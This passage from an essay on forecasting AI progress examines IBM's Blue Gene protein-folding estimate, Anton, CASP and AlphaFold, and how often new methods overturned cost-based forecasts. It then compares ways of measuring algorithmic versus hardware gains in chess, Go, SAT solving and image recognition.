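Other assumptions made the estimate too low. Meiron and colleagues estimated that a processor's useful speed is 0.5 to 10 percent of its peak, so the simulation would take 30 to 600 years instead of three. Many proteins also take milliseconds or longer to fold, and a single simulation shows only one of the paths a protein might follow.

Adding processors could not fully solve the problem, because each step depends on the result of the one before. To finish in three years, Blue Gene would have to complete 1,000 steps per second. Salon's *Blue Gene* (1999) described a machine with more than a million processors, about 30 for every atom in the simulation. They would all have to exchange results within a thousandth of a second. A forecaster who extrapolated only total operations per second would have missed this limit.

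### What simulation achieved

IBM's first large Blue Gene machine reached a peak of about a third of a petaflop in 2005. IBM scientists used it to study parts of the folding process in simulations that covered hundreds of nanoseconds to microseconds, far short of 100 microseconds.

A more specialised computer passed IBM's target a few years later. The research company founded by David Shaw built Anton, whose 512 chips did only molecular dynamics. In 2010 the company's scientists reported a simulation that covered a millisecond, ten times IBM's target, and had taken about 100 days. By the method in IBM's table, a petaflop machine would have needed about 32 years. Anton was faster because its chips calculated forces directly in hardware and exchanged results quickly, and its software avoided calculating most of the forces between distant atoms pair by pair.

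The protein in the millisecond run was already folded when the simulation began, and during the run it shifted between several slightly different shapes. Shaw's group simulated folding itself in other runs. In 2011 it reported that twelve small proteins, with 10 to 80 amino acids each, had folded in simulations into shapes close to those found by experiment.

Such simulations can show which parts of a protein form first and how long the process takes. They are much less useful for finding the shapes of proteins in general. At Anton's rate of about 10 microseconds a day, simulating a protein that takes one second to fold would take some 270 years. The results also depend on approximate formulas for the forces, and more computing would not correct errors in those formulas. Meiron and colleagues noted that standard programs, usually calibrated on proteins rich in coils called helices, needed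 changes for proteins made mainly of flat sheets.

Vijay Pande at Stanford University avoided computing one long sequence of steps by running thousands of short simulations on volunteers' computers. If a protein takes 10 microseconds to fold on average, about 1 percent of simulations lasting a tenth of a microsecond will show it folding, so ten thousand runs would give about 100 examples. This works only for proteins that fold in one sudden transition, without lingering in intermediate shapes.

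IBM had therefore made a reasonable rough estimate of the computing needed to simulate a small protein. Simulations of the planned length arrived about five years after Blue Gene was due, on hardware designed for the purpose. But Meiron and colleagues saw "no compelling argument" that brute-force simulation would solve the wider problem.

### Templates, fragments and related sequences

Other researchers tried to predict a protein's final shape from the known shapes of other proteins. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Teams receive the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results.

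The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. It averages the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. If those percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is about 84. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), a score near 20 means the prediction is largely random, 50 means the overall shape is right, and above 80 means most details are increasingly correct.

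The oldest reliable method uses a related protein as a template. Related proteins usually keep similar shapes even after their sequences have diverged widely, so a program can align a new sequence with a relative whose shape is known and copy that shape. Lupas and colleagues report that templates were the only source of information that worked reliably in the first CASP, and that adding physical calculations seemed to make the errors worse. Predictions made without a relative of known shape were essentially random.

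For proteins without a template, David Baker's group at the University of Washington developed fragment assembly. Its program, Rosetta, searches known structures for short stretches whose sequences resemble parts of the target protein. It tries many combinations of their shapes and favours those its scoring formula rates as more stable. Davis (2001) observed in a mailing-list post, *Progress on the protein folding problem*, that Rosetta had succeeded without Blue Gene, and suggested that the task might be less daunting than people had assumed. But methods that used physical calculations scaled poorly from small proteins to larger ones, and progress in CASP largely stopped between 2002 and 2016.

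The next advance used evidence from evolution. Suppose positions 20 and 95 touch in the folded protein. A mutation that puts a larger amino acid at position 20 may spoil the fit unless a smaller one appears at position 95. Across related proteins in many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. A program can line up the sequences, look for such pairs and infer which positions touch.

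This idea dates from the 1990s, but early programs confused direct and indirect links. If position 20 touches 95 and 95 touches 140, then 20 and 140 may change together even if they are far apart. From about 2010, researchers used statistical methods that could separate direct links from indirect ones by considering all pairs at once. These methods needed at least several hundred related sequences.

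In *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019) measured the improvement on proteins without templates. For a chain of 150 amino acids, they checked each program's 30 most confident predictions of contacts between distant positions. For years, about 20 percent of the best programs' predictions were correct. That share rose to 47 percent in 2016 and 70 percent in 2018, after researchers began to use deep neural networks that treated the table of possible contacts like an image.

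### AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 with AlphaFold, which built on this work. Its network estimated how likely two positions in the chain were to be at each of a range of distances, rather than predicting only whether they touched. The program turned these probabilities into a function that was lowest when the distances were most plausible, then adjusted the chain step by step to reduce the function's value. These steps don't follow the path a real protein takes as it folds, because the function describes only where the chain should end up.

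AlphaFold produced the best model for about a third of the targets. Two years later, AlphaFold 2 used a different design:

1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up with the target.
2. A network keeps one table of information about the sequences and another about pairs of positions, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. It can use attention to give more weight to the most helpful sequences.
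3. A second part of the network places the amino acids in three-dimensional space.
4. The program feeds the result back into the network and repeats the process three times.

Developers could train the whole network to improve the final shape, whereas the first AlphaFold's network predicted distances and a separate procedure produced the shape from them.

AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 in the 2020 contest. Results from the hardest targets, those with no detectable template, show the change most clearly:

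| CASP round | Best scores on the hardest targets |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Essentially random |
| 2002–2014 | Little overall progress |
| 2016 | About 40 |
| 2018 | Over 60 |
| 2020 | About 85 |

The last figure comes from a trend line in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the report by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) on the 2020 round. About two-thirds of all targets scored above 90, where the remaining differences are about as large as those expected from experimental error.

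The results were so good that one assessor wondered whether the team had cheated. Lupas's group tested this with a protein from a microbe. The group had X-ray data for the protein but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure, so nobody could have known the answer. Starting from AlphaFold 2's prediction, the group solved the structure readily.

### What specialists expected

Few specialists had published dates for this goal. Lupas and colleagues recall that in 1997 a CASP organiser called the results encouraging but "still a very long way from anything that could be useful". In 1999 a biochemist told Salon that structures good enough for drug design were "still a long way off". Neither gave a date that could be checked.

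In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had developed a neural network for the same problem, gave one of the few quantified forecasts. He thought the average score might reach about 85 in four years if the recent trend continued, but saw no strong reason to expect it to continue. He also warned that new experimental structures were not appearing any faster, so waiting for more data would not help.

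AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that he had privately expected scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s, and might have thought them impossible without molecular dynamics. This is weaker evidence than a forecast published beforehand, but it is fairly credible because it was embarrassing to admit. His published forecast also underestimated the pace of progress, although he extrapolated it from the performance of the whole field, not from the cost of any one method.

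Others had also expected physics to be necessary. In 2008 CASP added a category for improving rough models, on the assumption that atomic accuracy would require physical calculations. In 2021 Kryshtafovych and colleagues judged that this assumption appeared incorrect. Only four methods in the 2020 round improved their starting models on average, and none approached the accuracy that AlphaFold 2 achieved directly.

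### Comparing the costs

Thompson and colleagues, who also relate CASP scores to computing, give a figure of about 1.2 × 10²² operations, apparently for AlphaFold 2. This is probably too high for its main training run, which took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, because those cores could have performed at most about 7 × 10²¹ operations in that time. With either figure, training the network required less than an eighth of the computing that IBM had estimated for simulating one fold.

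That comparison overstates AlphaFold 2's advantage, because simulation programs can avoid calculating most distant pairs. If this reduced the computation by the full factor of 150, one simulated fold would take about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, and training would take as many operations as 10 to 20 simulated folds. But developers need to train the network only once. A prediction for a typical protein then takes a few minutes on a graphics processor, or roughly 10¹⁶ operations, which is tens of thousands of times fewer than even the reduced simulation. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

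A protein that folds in one second takes 10,000 times as much computing to simulate as one that folds in 100 microseconds, whereas folding time makes no difference to the computing AlphaFold 2 needs. AlphaFold 2 was a change of method in the strict sense, and no extrapolation of the computing needed for simulation could have captured it.

Computing was only part of the cost. AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held about 170,000 experimental structures by 2020. Lupas and colleagues say the necessary data took decades of work and many billions of dollars of public money to produce. DeepMind paid for none of this. OpenAI similarly trained Whisper on captions that other people had written.

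The method may not have had to wait for so many structures. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues later built OpenFold, an open version of AlphaFold 2, and trained it on smaller collections. With only 1,000 proteins, it was slightly more accurate than the 2018 AlphaFold. The archive already held about 11,000 structures when IBM announced Blue Gene. This suggests that the number of known structures was not the main obstacle, but it doesn't show that AlphaFold 2 could have worked in 1999, because OpenFold also used databases of related sequences that were far larger than those available then.

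### A different question

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape, but it doesn't show how the protein folds into that shape. Meiron and colleagues had warned in 2005 against treating these as one problem. Allen and colleagues had described the scientific goal of IBM's Blue Gene as understanding the mechanisms of folding. AlphaFold 2 didn't reach that goal, and Anton came much closer.

Public accounts of Blue Gene included larger promises. Salon wrote that solving the folding puzzle would let scientists repair defective proteins and design new ones. In *IBM gears up to gene challenge*, Crease (2003) expected that being able to simulate folding could transform medicine. For many of these uses, researchers need the final shape more than the path to it. Anyone who took IBM's 10²³ operations as the computation needed to find protein shapes was using an estimate for the harder problem of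 simulating the path.

The folding path still matters for diseases in which proteins fold wrongly and clump together. AlQuraishi wrote in 2020 that working out how proteins fold might take 5, 10 or 100 years. He expected engineering to close most other gaps in structure prediction.

### Prediction since 2020

Nature's *After AlphaFold* (2022) reported that AlphaFold's influence still dominated the next CASP. Much of the effort had moved to predicting the structures of groups of proteins that work together. In 2024, DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs introduced AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. In that year's CASP, at least one team predicted the correct overall fold for every protein domain (a part of a protein that folds as a unit). The shapes of RNA molecules and some large complexes remained harder to predict.

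By 2026, work on a single protein chain usually started from a predicted structure. Epoch AI finds that specialised models such as AlphaFold, which predicts structures, use about a tenth as much computing in training as the biggest protein language models, which learn from sequences much as chatbots learn from text.

Neural networks have also begun to replace some simulations. In 2025 Microsoft researchers published BioEmu, which generates thousands of a folded protein's possible shapes in about an hour on one graphics processor. They trained it partly on more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, 2,000 times as much simulated time as IBM had planned for its single fold. BioEmu estimates how common each shape is but not the order in which the protein moves between them, so researchers who want to follow a protein as it folds still have to simulate it.

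## Counting how often a new method did the work

IBM estimated the computing power needed to simulate how a protein folds, but a neural network found the shapes without simulating the folding. In Go, speech recognition and translation, the method that succeeded was also not the one whose requirements the forecaster had estimated. Chess was the only case where the method in use at the time of the forecast reached the goal. The provisional count is therefore four new methods in five cases.

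| Goal | Forecast | Method priced | Date implied | Method that reached the goal | Date reached | Error in the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | Deep Thought team, 1990 | Full-width search | 1992 | Full-width search | 1997 | 5 years too early |
| Go champion | Hsu in IEEE Spectrum, 2007 | Brute-force search | By 2017 | Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks | 2016 | Up to a year too late |
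| Human-level speech recognition | Moore, 2003 | Hidden Markov models | None | Neural networks | 2016–2024 | No date to score |
| Translation that can replace a human's for ordinary purposes | ALPAC, 1966 | Hand-written rules, with or without editors | None | Neural networks trained on text | 2016 to the mid-2020s | No date to score |
| Protein shapes | IBM, 2001 | Simulation of folding | About 2008 | Neural network trained on known structures | 2020 | 12 years too early |

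The date for the protein forecast is based on IBM's machine being ready in 2005 and then running for a little over three years. Two of the three forecasts with dates were too early, and the third was nearly right.

### Why the old dates were not too late

A new method makes the old forecast date too late only if the forecaster was about right on how much computing the old method needed and how fast the supply of computing would grow. IBM's estimate was for a small protein that folds quickly. For a protein that takes a second to fold, the same calculation gives a date of about 2021 if computing doubles every year, and the real date would have been later because extra processors help only up to a point. Anyone who took IBM's figure as the computing needed to find protein shapes in general therefore expected them too soon, and AlphaFold 2 shortened the delay.

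Silver and Hassabis wrote that brute-force methods "don't have a chance" in Go. If they were right, Hsu's date for Go was also much too early for his own method.

Moore's estimate gives a date only if a growth rate is assumed. If the hours of training recordings had doubled every year from 140 in 2003, they would have reached his range between 2015 and 2019, about when machines matched ordinary transcribers. With tenfold growth per decade, they would have reached it between about 2040 and 2050. The same R can therefore give a date that is nearly right or decades late. For ALPAC there is no sensible date to calculate, because most of the cost was typing and editing, which were not getting steadily cheaper.

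The belief that cost-based forecasts predict dates that are too late comes largely from how people interpreted the forecasts that gave no date. Readers took ALPAC's cost figures to mean that machine translation was hopeless. Specialists who made no cost estimates sometimes erred in the same direction, as when Coulom guessed in 2014 that computers would need another ten years to master Go.

### How the count moves

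The count of four depends on several choices, and reasonable people could make each of them differently.

| Choice | Effect | New methods out of five |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts as scored above | – | 4 |
| The chess clock starts with Simon in 1957 | Full-width search counts as new | 5 |
| A new method must do more than lower the old cost curve | Speech drops out | 3 |
| The protein goal is to simulate a fold | Simulation reached it by 2011 | 3 |
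| The Go forecast prices the best method of 2007 | AlphaGo counts as an improvement to Monte Carlo search | 3 |
| The last three choices together | Only translation remains | 1 |

The start date matters most in chess, where the winning method was still to come in 1957 but was in wide use by about 1980. Similarly, a forecaster who began with the speech systems of 2012 or the protein programs of 2018 would already have seen neural networks in use. The count of new methods must fall as the start date approaches the finish, because the winning method will already exist by then and so won't count as new.

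Speech is the doubtful case under a strict definition, because the evidence that neural networks changed the slope is weak. A loose definition that counted any important new component would raise the total to five by adding Deep Blue, which had custom chips and rules for searching some lines more deeply than others.

Go is a less certain case than it looks. Hsu made his forecast a year after Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, but based it on a method that hardly any Go programmers were using. It is debatable whether the neural networks that AlphaGo added to that search were an improvement or a change of method, though the strength of its value network favours calling them a change.

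Changing the goal can change which method reaches it, or only the date. IBM's scientists wanted to understand how proteins fold, and by that standard simulation succeeded, two or three years after the implied date. In Go, choosing a smaller board as the goal would have made the date earlier, but brute force still would not have been the method that succeeded. IEEE Spectrum describes a game on a 9-by-9 board in August 2009 in which the Monte Carlo program Fuego played at grandmaster level.

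The wait between forecast and goal was seven years in chess, nine in Go, at least 13 in speech, 19 for protein shapes and at least 50 in translation. Chess, the one clear success for a current method, had the shortest wait. Five cases are too few to establish that a new method is more likely after a longer wait, but the pattern is plausible because researchers have more time to find something better.

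### Why famous cases mislead

These five cases are well known partly because their outcomes surprised people. Forecasts that were based on the current method and turned out roughly right are less interesting to read about, so few writers retell them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a new method reached the goal in 30 of 100 forecasts and the current method did in the other 70. If writers retell 60 percent of the new-method cases because they are surprising, but only 10 percent of the others, readers hear about 18 new-method cases and 7 current-method cases. New methods then seem to account for 72 percent of cases, when their true share is 30 percent.

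The cases also leave out goals that nobody has reached, which have no winning method to count. If the forecast date for such a goal has passed, the forecast was too early by an unknown number of years. Including only completed cases therefore makes forecasts look less premature than they were.

Even without these problems, five cases would be too few. If they were a random sample, four out of five would give a 95 percent confidence interval for the true share of 28 percent to over 99 percent.

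*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that most arguments about forecasts of ten years or more rely on a few examples. Supporters list some that look prescient, and skeptics list some that failed badly. Larger samples partly fix this, but none of the available ones directly measures how often a new method beat the one a forecast had assumed.

### How often better methods arrive

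In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that, in many areas, better algorithms had produced much larger gains than faster processors. Its only example was progress in linear solvers. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) tested the idea on 113 families of algorithms, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family contains all the algorithms that solve the same problem, such as sorting a list.

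An algorithm counted as an improvement only if it changed how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. For a million items, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs a trillion, whereas one that takes n log n needs about 20 million. This criterion is close to the strict definition of a change of method, because the advantage increases with the size of the problem.

On average, researchers improved a family in this way only 1.44 times after its first algorithm. Nearly half the families showed little or no gain, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, mostly because someone replaced an algorithm whose steps grew exponentially. For example, building the best possible search tree once took exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to n³ steps, and in the same year Hu and Tucker reduced it to about n log n. No exact method has beaten that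 since. For a thousand items, Hu and Tucker's improvement alone cut the work about 100,000-fold.

Someone who based a forecast on the first algorithm and expected nothing better would therefore have been about right for nearly half of these problems, a much lower rate of surprise than four out of five. But Sherry and Thompson included only exact algorithms, which guarantee the correct answer. Some of those can't be improved because they are already mathematically optimal, and nobody has shown such a limit for transcribing speech or playing Go well. The winning programs in Go, speech, translation and protein structure all used approximate methods, which the study excludes. The rate for AI goals is probably higher than in this sample, though we can't tell from this sample how much higher.

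AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for sudden jumps in technology more broadly. For each trend, the researchers extended the past rate of progress and calculated how many years early a new result arrived. In their worked example, a measure stands at 600 units and grows by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

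The researchers examined 38 trends and found a jump worth more than ten years of progress in 20 of them. Twelve trends had at least one jump that was worth more than a century of progress and departed clearly from a well-established trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was worth about 2,000 years of progress in the speed of messages. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they treat their figures as a loose upper limit for similar technologies.

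The choice of measure affected the results as much as it did in the five AI cases. Of the 88 jumps, 73 came from 16 trends that each tracked a single product feature, such as ship size. Six trends tracked something closer to a product's purpose, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day, and together had only two jumps. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, a jump of about 7,000 years, but it is unclear whether they were more cost-effective.

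A new method can also replace an old one without causing a jump. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, used a new method but did not put the contest's error rate more than ten years ahead of its trend, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years to compare it with. Soon after the first jet-propelled car, the land speed record began rising by 164 miles per hour a year, up from 1.8. No single record was more than 25 years ahead of the trend, but a forecast based on the old rate would soon have been badly wrong. Counting jumps therefore misses some of the changes of method that matter most to a cost-based forecast. It also includes jumps that need no new method, such as those caused by a sudden decision to build something much bigger.

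### Early dates and late ones

Many forecasters expected advances too soon. Simon was 30 years early on chess, Dostert several decades early on translation, and Turing about 25 years early on a convincing conversation. Simon and Dostert had not calculated what their methods would need. The forecasts in the table that were based on calculations missed by 1 to 12 years, but a handful of remembered cases is weak evidence that calculation helps.

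Longer lists of forecasts also contain many dates that were too early. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely before 2000. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely.

Speech specialists kept moving their forecasts later. In 1997 their median date for twelve developments, including human-level accuracy, was 2010, according to Moore and Marxer. In 2009 it was 2028. The specialists had expected booking flights by voice over the telephone to be normal by 2007, but in 2015 their median date was 2032, and 41 percent said it would never happen. One likely reason is that travellers had started booking on websites, so booking by voice no longer mattered much.

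Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Forecasts made with quantitative methods, such as extending a numerical trend, were the most accurate about when something would happen. Experts' forecasts were the most likely to describe events that eventually happened, as Simon's chess forecast did.

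The project behind that study began with 310 forecasts and later grew. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that analysts working for the US Defense Department extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Each forecast had to name a technology, an event and a time frame. Short-term forecasts did better than longer ones, and six of the eight forecasting methods did better than random guessing.

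More than half of the extracted forecasts are missing from the results, and they may differ from the rest. Muehlhauser was not convinced by the random guesses that the analysts used for comparison. He also points out that people choose what to forecast, so a method may score well because its users picked easier questions. This is a concern here because people who extend numerical trends need to pick something that already has a steady trend. The problem is less likely to affect the finding that errors fall on both sides, which agrees with the five AI cases.

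### How far cost curves miss

A forecast can also miss by years when nothing unusual happens. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, measured such errors for 62 technologies, from beer to computer memory, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted formulas to the data available at a past date and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law, which assumes that costs fall as a power of the total amount produced, did about as well as the general form of Moore's law, which assumes that they fall by a steady percentage each year.

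Their forecast for home solar electricity, which used data up to 2009, shows how large an error to expect. The central estimate was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. On that trend, costs fall threefold in a decade, so an error of a factor of two in cost corresponds to about six years, and a factor of five to about fifteen. The misses of 5 and 12 years for chess and protein shapes are therefore not unusually large, although both came sooner after the forecast than these solar figures would suggest.

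Checking a forecast against a second formula gives little protection. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one of these two laws forecasts a cost that is too high or too low, the other usually errs in the same direction by a similar amount. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, suggest stating the likely error along with the forecast. They modeled the cost of each of 53 technologies as a steady trend plus random shocks that add up over time. The errors for all 53 then followed roughly the same distribution, so a forecaster can estimate the likely error for a new technology in advance.

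These results may make cost curves look more reliable than they are for AI. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if it had at least ten years of unbroken cost and production data, all in the same unit. A product that a rival displaced after six years would not qualify, so the sample favours technologies that lasted. The famous AI cases are skewed the other way, towards surprises.

The curves also follow the price of a product however its makers produce it, so a new manufacturing process becomes part of the trend. Moore and IBM instead estimated what one particular method would require, so their curves could not include its replacement. The nearest equivalent in AI is a trend in results across the whole field, such as the shrinking handicaps of Go programs. Extending that trend gave a date only three years late, without any assumption about which method would succeed.

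### New methods that disappointed

Counting only successful new methods leaves out those that people expected to help but that never did. In chess, programmers tried to reuse conclusions from one part of a search in other parts, a technique called the method of analogy. According to Hsu's IEEE Spectrum article, the technique made the search three or four times smaller but slowed the program by about the same factor. His plan for Go depended on getting a version of the same idea to work.

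Some new methods are faster only in theory. Coppersmith and Winograd's 1990 algorithm for multiplying tables of numbers scales better than earlier ones as the tables grow, but its fixed overhead is enormous. Sherry and Thompson knew of no program that used it or its successors. In the algorithm families they could check, though, better scaling rarely came with higher fixed overhead.

CASP's organisers had counted on physical refinement of rough protein models, but AlphaFold 2 made it largely unnecessary. Moore had hoped for more structured models of speech, but the networks that succeeded had less built-in structure than the models they replaced.

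Announced breakthroughs have a poor record more generally. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judges the forecasts in MIT's Technology Review to be poor, and blames the magazine's likely emphasis on new science as the source of new technology. It suggests instead watching components that improve rapidly for decades, such as computer chips.

One successful new method is enough to overturn a cost-based forecast, so the failure of any particular candidate is weak evidence about whether some new method will arrive. That failure matters much more to a forecaster who names the new method and predicts its date. The speech surveys contain both kinds of error, expecting an old method to last too long and expecting a new one too soon. In 2003 the median respondent expected most recognisers to keep using n-grams, which predict a word from the few before it, until 2100. By 2015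 that date had moved to 2030. The median respondent in 2015 also expected deep neural networks to replace all the major components of speech systems by 2022, but in 2021 the expected date was 2025.

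## Measuring how much better methods contribute

In the date formula, h is the factor by which better methods cut the required computing each year. Chip prices are easy to look up, but researchers have to infer h from the record of past programs. Some use regression, which fits a line through historical results to see how closely performance followed computing. Others use a swap test, running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. In chess, computing accounts for 88 percent of the variation in strength under regression, but for half or less of the improvement under a swap test.

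### What regression can show

In their 2022 paper comparing the computing behind AlphaGo and Deep Blue, Thompson and colleagues plotted performance in several fields against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line to each plot. The usual measure of fit is R², the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. It is 100 percent if every program lies exactly on the line, and zero if a program's computing power doesn't help predict its performance.

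| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points of GDT_TS | 87% |
| Temperature three days ahead | 22 | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% |

For protein structure prediction, a search of about 200 papers found usable computing figures for only five programs, including AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2. Fitting a line to performance against computing for those five attributes the gains from AlphaFold 2's new design to computing, along with the gains from its larger training run.

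The 12 percent of variation in chess that computing leaves unexplained does not measure how much methods contributed. Suppose computing doubles every year, and programs gain 50 Elo points a year from faster machines and another 50 from better methods. Every program then lies exactly on a line that rises 100 points per doubling, so R² is 100 percent even though methods supplied half the gain. Regression can't separate two causes that grow together, so a regression on computing alone attributes the gains from both to computing.

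The real chess figures may contain some of this error. A gain of 242 points for ten times the computing is about 73 per doubling. That is close to what self-play experiments found in the early 1980s, but more than twice the roughly 30 points that a doubling was worth by 2014. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that computing's share includes "implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it". They also argue that computing causes improvement, because engineers in these fields have tested this directly, for instance by running a weather model for longer. Such tests are good evidence that computing helps, but they don't show how much of the historical gain came from it.

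The unexplained half in Go is no better an estimate of what methods contributed. It includes the benefit of Monte Carlo tree search, but also differences in skill between programming teams and errors in the ratings, since the researchers had to work out the ratings from handicap games. When they used the logarithm of the Elo rating instead of the rating itself, computing's share rose from 49 to 63 percent.

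Some methods also need a lot of computing power before they work at all. Training AlphaGo's networks on the machines of 1997, for instance, would have been hopeless. The networks and the hardware were both necessary, so no single division of the credit between them is correct.

### Old and new chess programs

A swap test can separate the effects of causes that grow together, because the experimenter decides which program runs on which machine. Hippke's finding that Stockfish 8 matches Kasparov on a 1994 desktop computer came from such a test. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes how he ran 10,000 simulated matches with limits on how many positions the program could search, then converted those limits into computer speeds instead of using a 1994 machine. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2850 at 68 million instructions a second, and a good 1994 desktop chip ran about 70 million.

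Hippke estimated the saving from better methods at two to three orders of magnitude, equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress. The saving was smaller at 1980s computer speeds, because no program can play well when it examines so few positions.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) first ran Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, on a modern machine against Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, so he could not measure how much weaker Rebel was. He then compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish and found that the older one needed 32 times as much computing to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, desktop processors of similar price became about eight times faster. Better methods therefore contributed five of the eight doublings in the combined gain, or about 62 percent, and faster hardware contributed the other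 three.

Hippke himself estimated that better methods contributed 50 to 70 percent. He found that an eightfold speed-up raised the 2013 version's rating by 189 Elo points. The two versions were 379 points apart on a public rating list and 631 apart in the Stockfish team's self-tests, which tend to exaggerate differences. He divided 189 by each of these figures and attributed the resulting 50 or 30 percent to hardware and the rest to methods.

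This probably understates the contribution of methods. Self-tests compare versions on equal machines, so the 631 points include no hardware gain, and the total improvement over the eight years would be 631 plus 189, or 820 points. Methods then account for 77 percent of the total. The same correction to the rating-list figure gives 67 percent. All these results come from games with a limit of 30 seconds or less, and slower games might give a different split.

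### The SAT time leap

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran the most complete swap test. A SAT solver looks for a way to set yes-or-no variables so that a logical formula comes out true. They took three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019, and ran each on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. The solvers had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The average numbers solved were:

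| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one, and Fichte and colleagues concluded that methods had mattered at least as much as hardware. Replacing only the computer adds 27 solved problems, replacing only the solvers adds 41, and replacing both adds 138. About half of the improvement therefore requires both new methods and new hardware, which makes it harder to tell how much each contributed.

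The order of the upgrades then determines how much credit each receives. If the new solvers come first, they add 41 of the 138 problems, or 30 percent. If the new computer comes first, the solvers add 111, or 80 percent. The Shapley value, a common compromise, averages the possible orders and gives the solvers 55 percent. This may divide the credit fairly, but it doesn't predict what happens when only one of the two improves.

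Individual programs also varied widely around these averages. Grasp, the oldest solver, solved 73 problems on the 1999 computer and only 76 on the 2019 one. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new computer but just 77 on the old one, fewer than either of the other two modern solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspected its developers had tuned it to modern hardware. The researchers had also excluded recent test problems that were too large for the old machine, so the results may understate the new solvers' advantage.

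### Matching old performance or new

Shortly before Hippke's second test, Paul Christiano offered a prize of up to $10,000 for a chess experiment that would separate better software from software that is merely better adapted to large computers. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) proposed measuring how little computing the new program needs to match the old one at its original strength, and how much the old program needs to match the new one at today's strength.

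The answers differ whenever the two programs benefit differently from extra computing. Suppose that an old program's rating is a₁ + b₁ × log C, where C is its computing, and a new program's is a₂ + b₂ × log C. To reach a rating P, the old program needs more computing than the new one by a factor whose logarithm is

(P − a₁)/b₁ − (P − a₂)/b₂

If b₁ and b₂ are equal, P cancels out and the saving is the same at every level of play. If the new program gains more from each increase in computing, the saving grows with P. In a hypothetical example, both programs reach a rating of 2000 with one unit of computing, and each tenfold increase in computing adds 200 points to the old program's rating and 250 to the new one's. The old program then needs ten times as much computing as the new one to reach 3000, and a hundred times as much to reach 4000.

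To predict when smaller developers could copy today's systems, a forecaster needs to know what better methods save at today's level of capability. If the forecast is about a goal that nobody has reached, the forecaster needs the saving at that higher level, which nobody can measure yet.

Neural networks complicate the measurement because most of their computing may happen during training, before the test begins. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge that took more computing to produce than the old program's developers could have used. A reader replied that the Go program KataGo, running on a single processor core with one playout per move, plays at 5 dan on a popular server, a rank that older programs can't reach even on large clusters. But training its network on twenty-year-old machines would have been impractical. A test that counted only the computing used during play would greatly overstate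 how much computing the better method saves.

### From Grace to Epoch AI

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) was an early comparison across fields, including chess, Go and SAT solving. Gains from better methods were about 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware, so methods supplied about a third to half of the total.

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much computing later neural networks needed to match the accuracy AlexNet reached on ImageNet in 2012. Gundlach and colleagues report that the amount had fallen 44-fold by 2019. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives the rate as one doubling of efficiency every 16 months, or about 1.7× a year. Chips that doubled in performance every two years would have improved about 11-fold over the same period. The 44-fold figure leaves out any gains that appear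 only at accuracies higher than AlexNet's. Ajeya Cotra drew on Hernandez and Brown's work for a well-known forecast of advanced AI.

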